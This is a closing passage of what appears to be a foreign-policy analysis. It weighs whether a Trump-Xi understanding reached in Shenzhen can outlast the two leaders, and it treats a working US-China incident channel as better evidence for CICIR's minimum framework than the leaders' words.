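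The friendship may not last long enough for anyone to see what it can achieve. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "As long as you and I are in charge", but he has about two years left in office. Jervis's warning that leaders cannot bind their successors applies especially to agreements that exist mainly as two men's memories of a conversation. An earlier test may come if the trade truce lapses in January. If the incident channel keeps working after that, with its staff and definitions in place, that would be better evidence for CICIR's minimum framework than anything the two leaders said in November.
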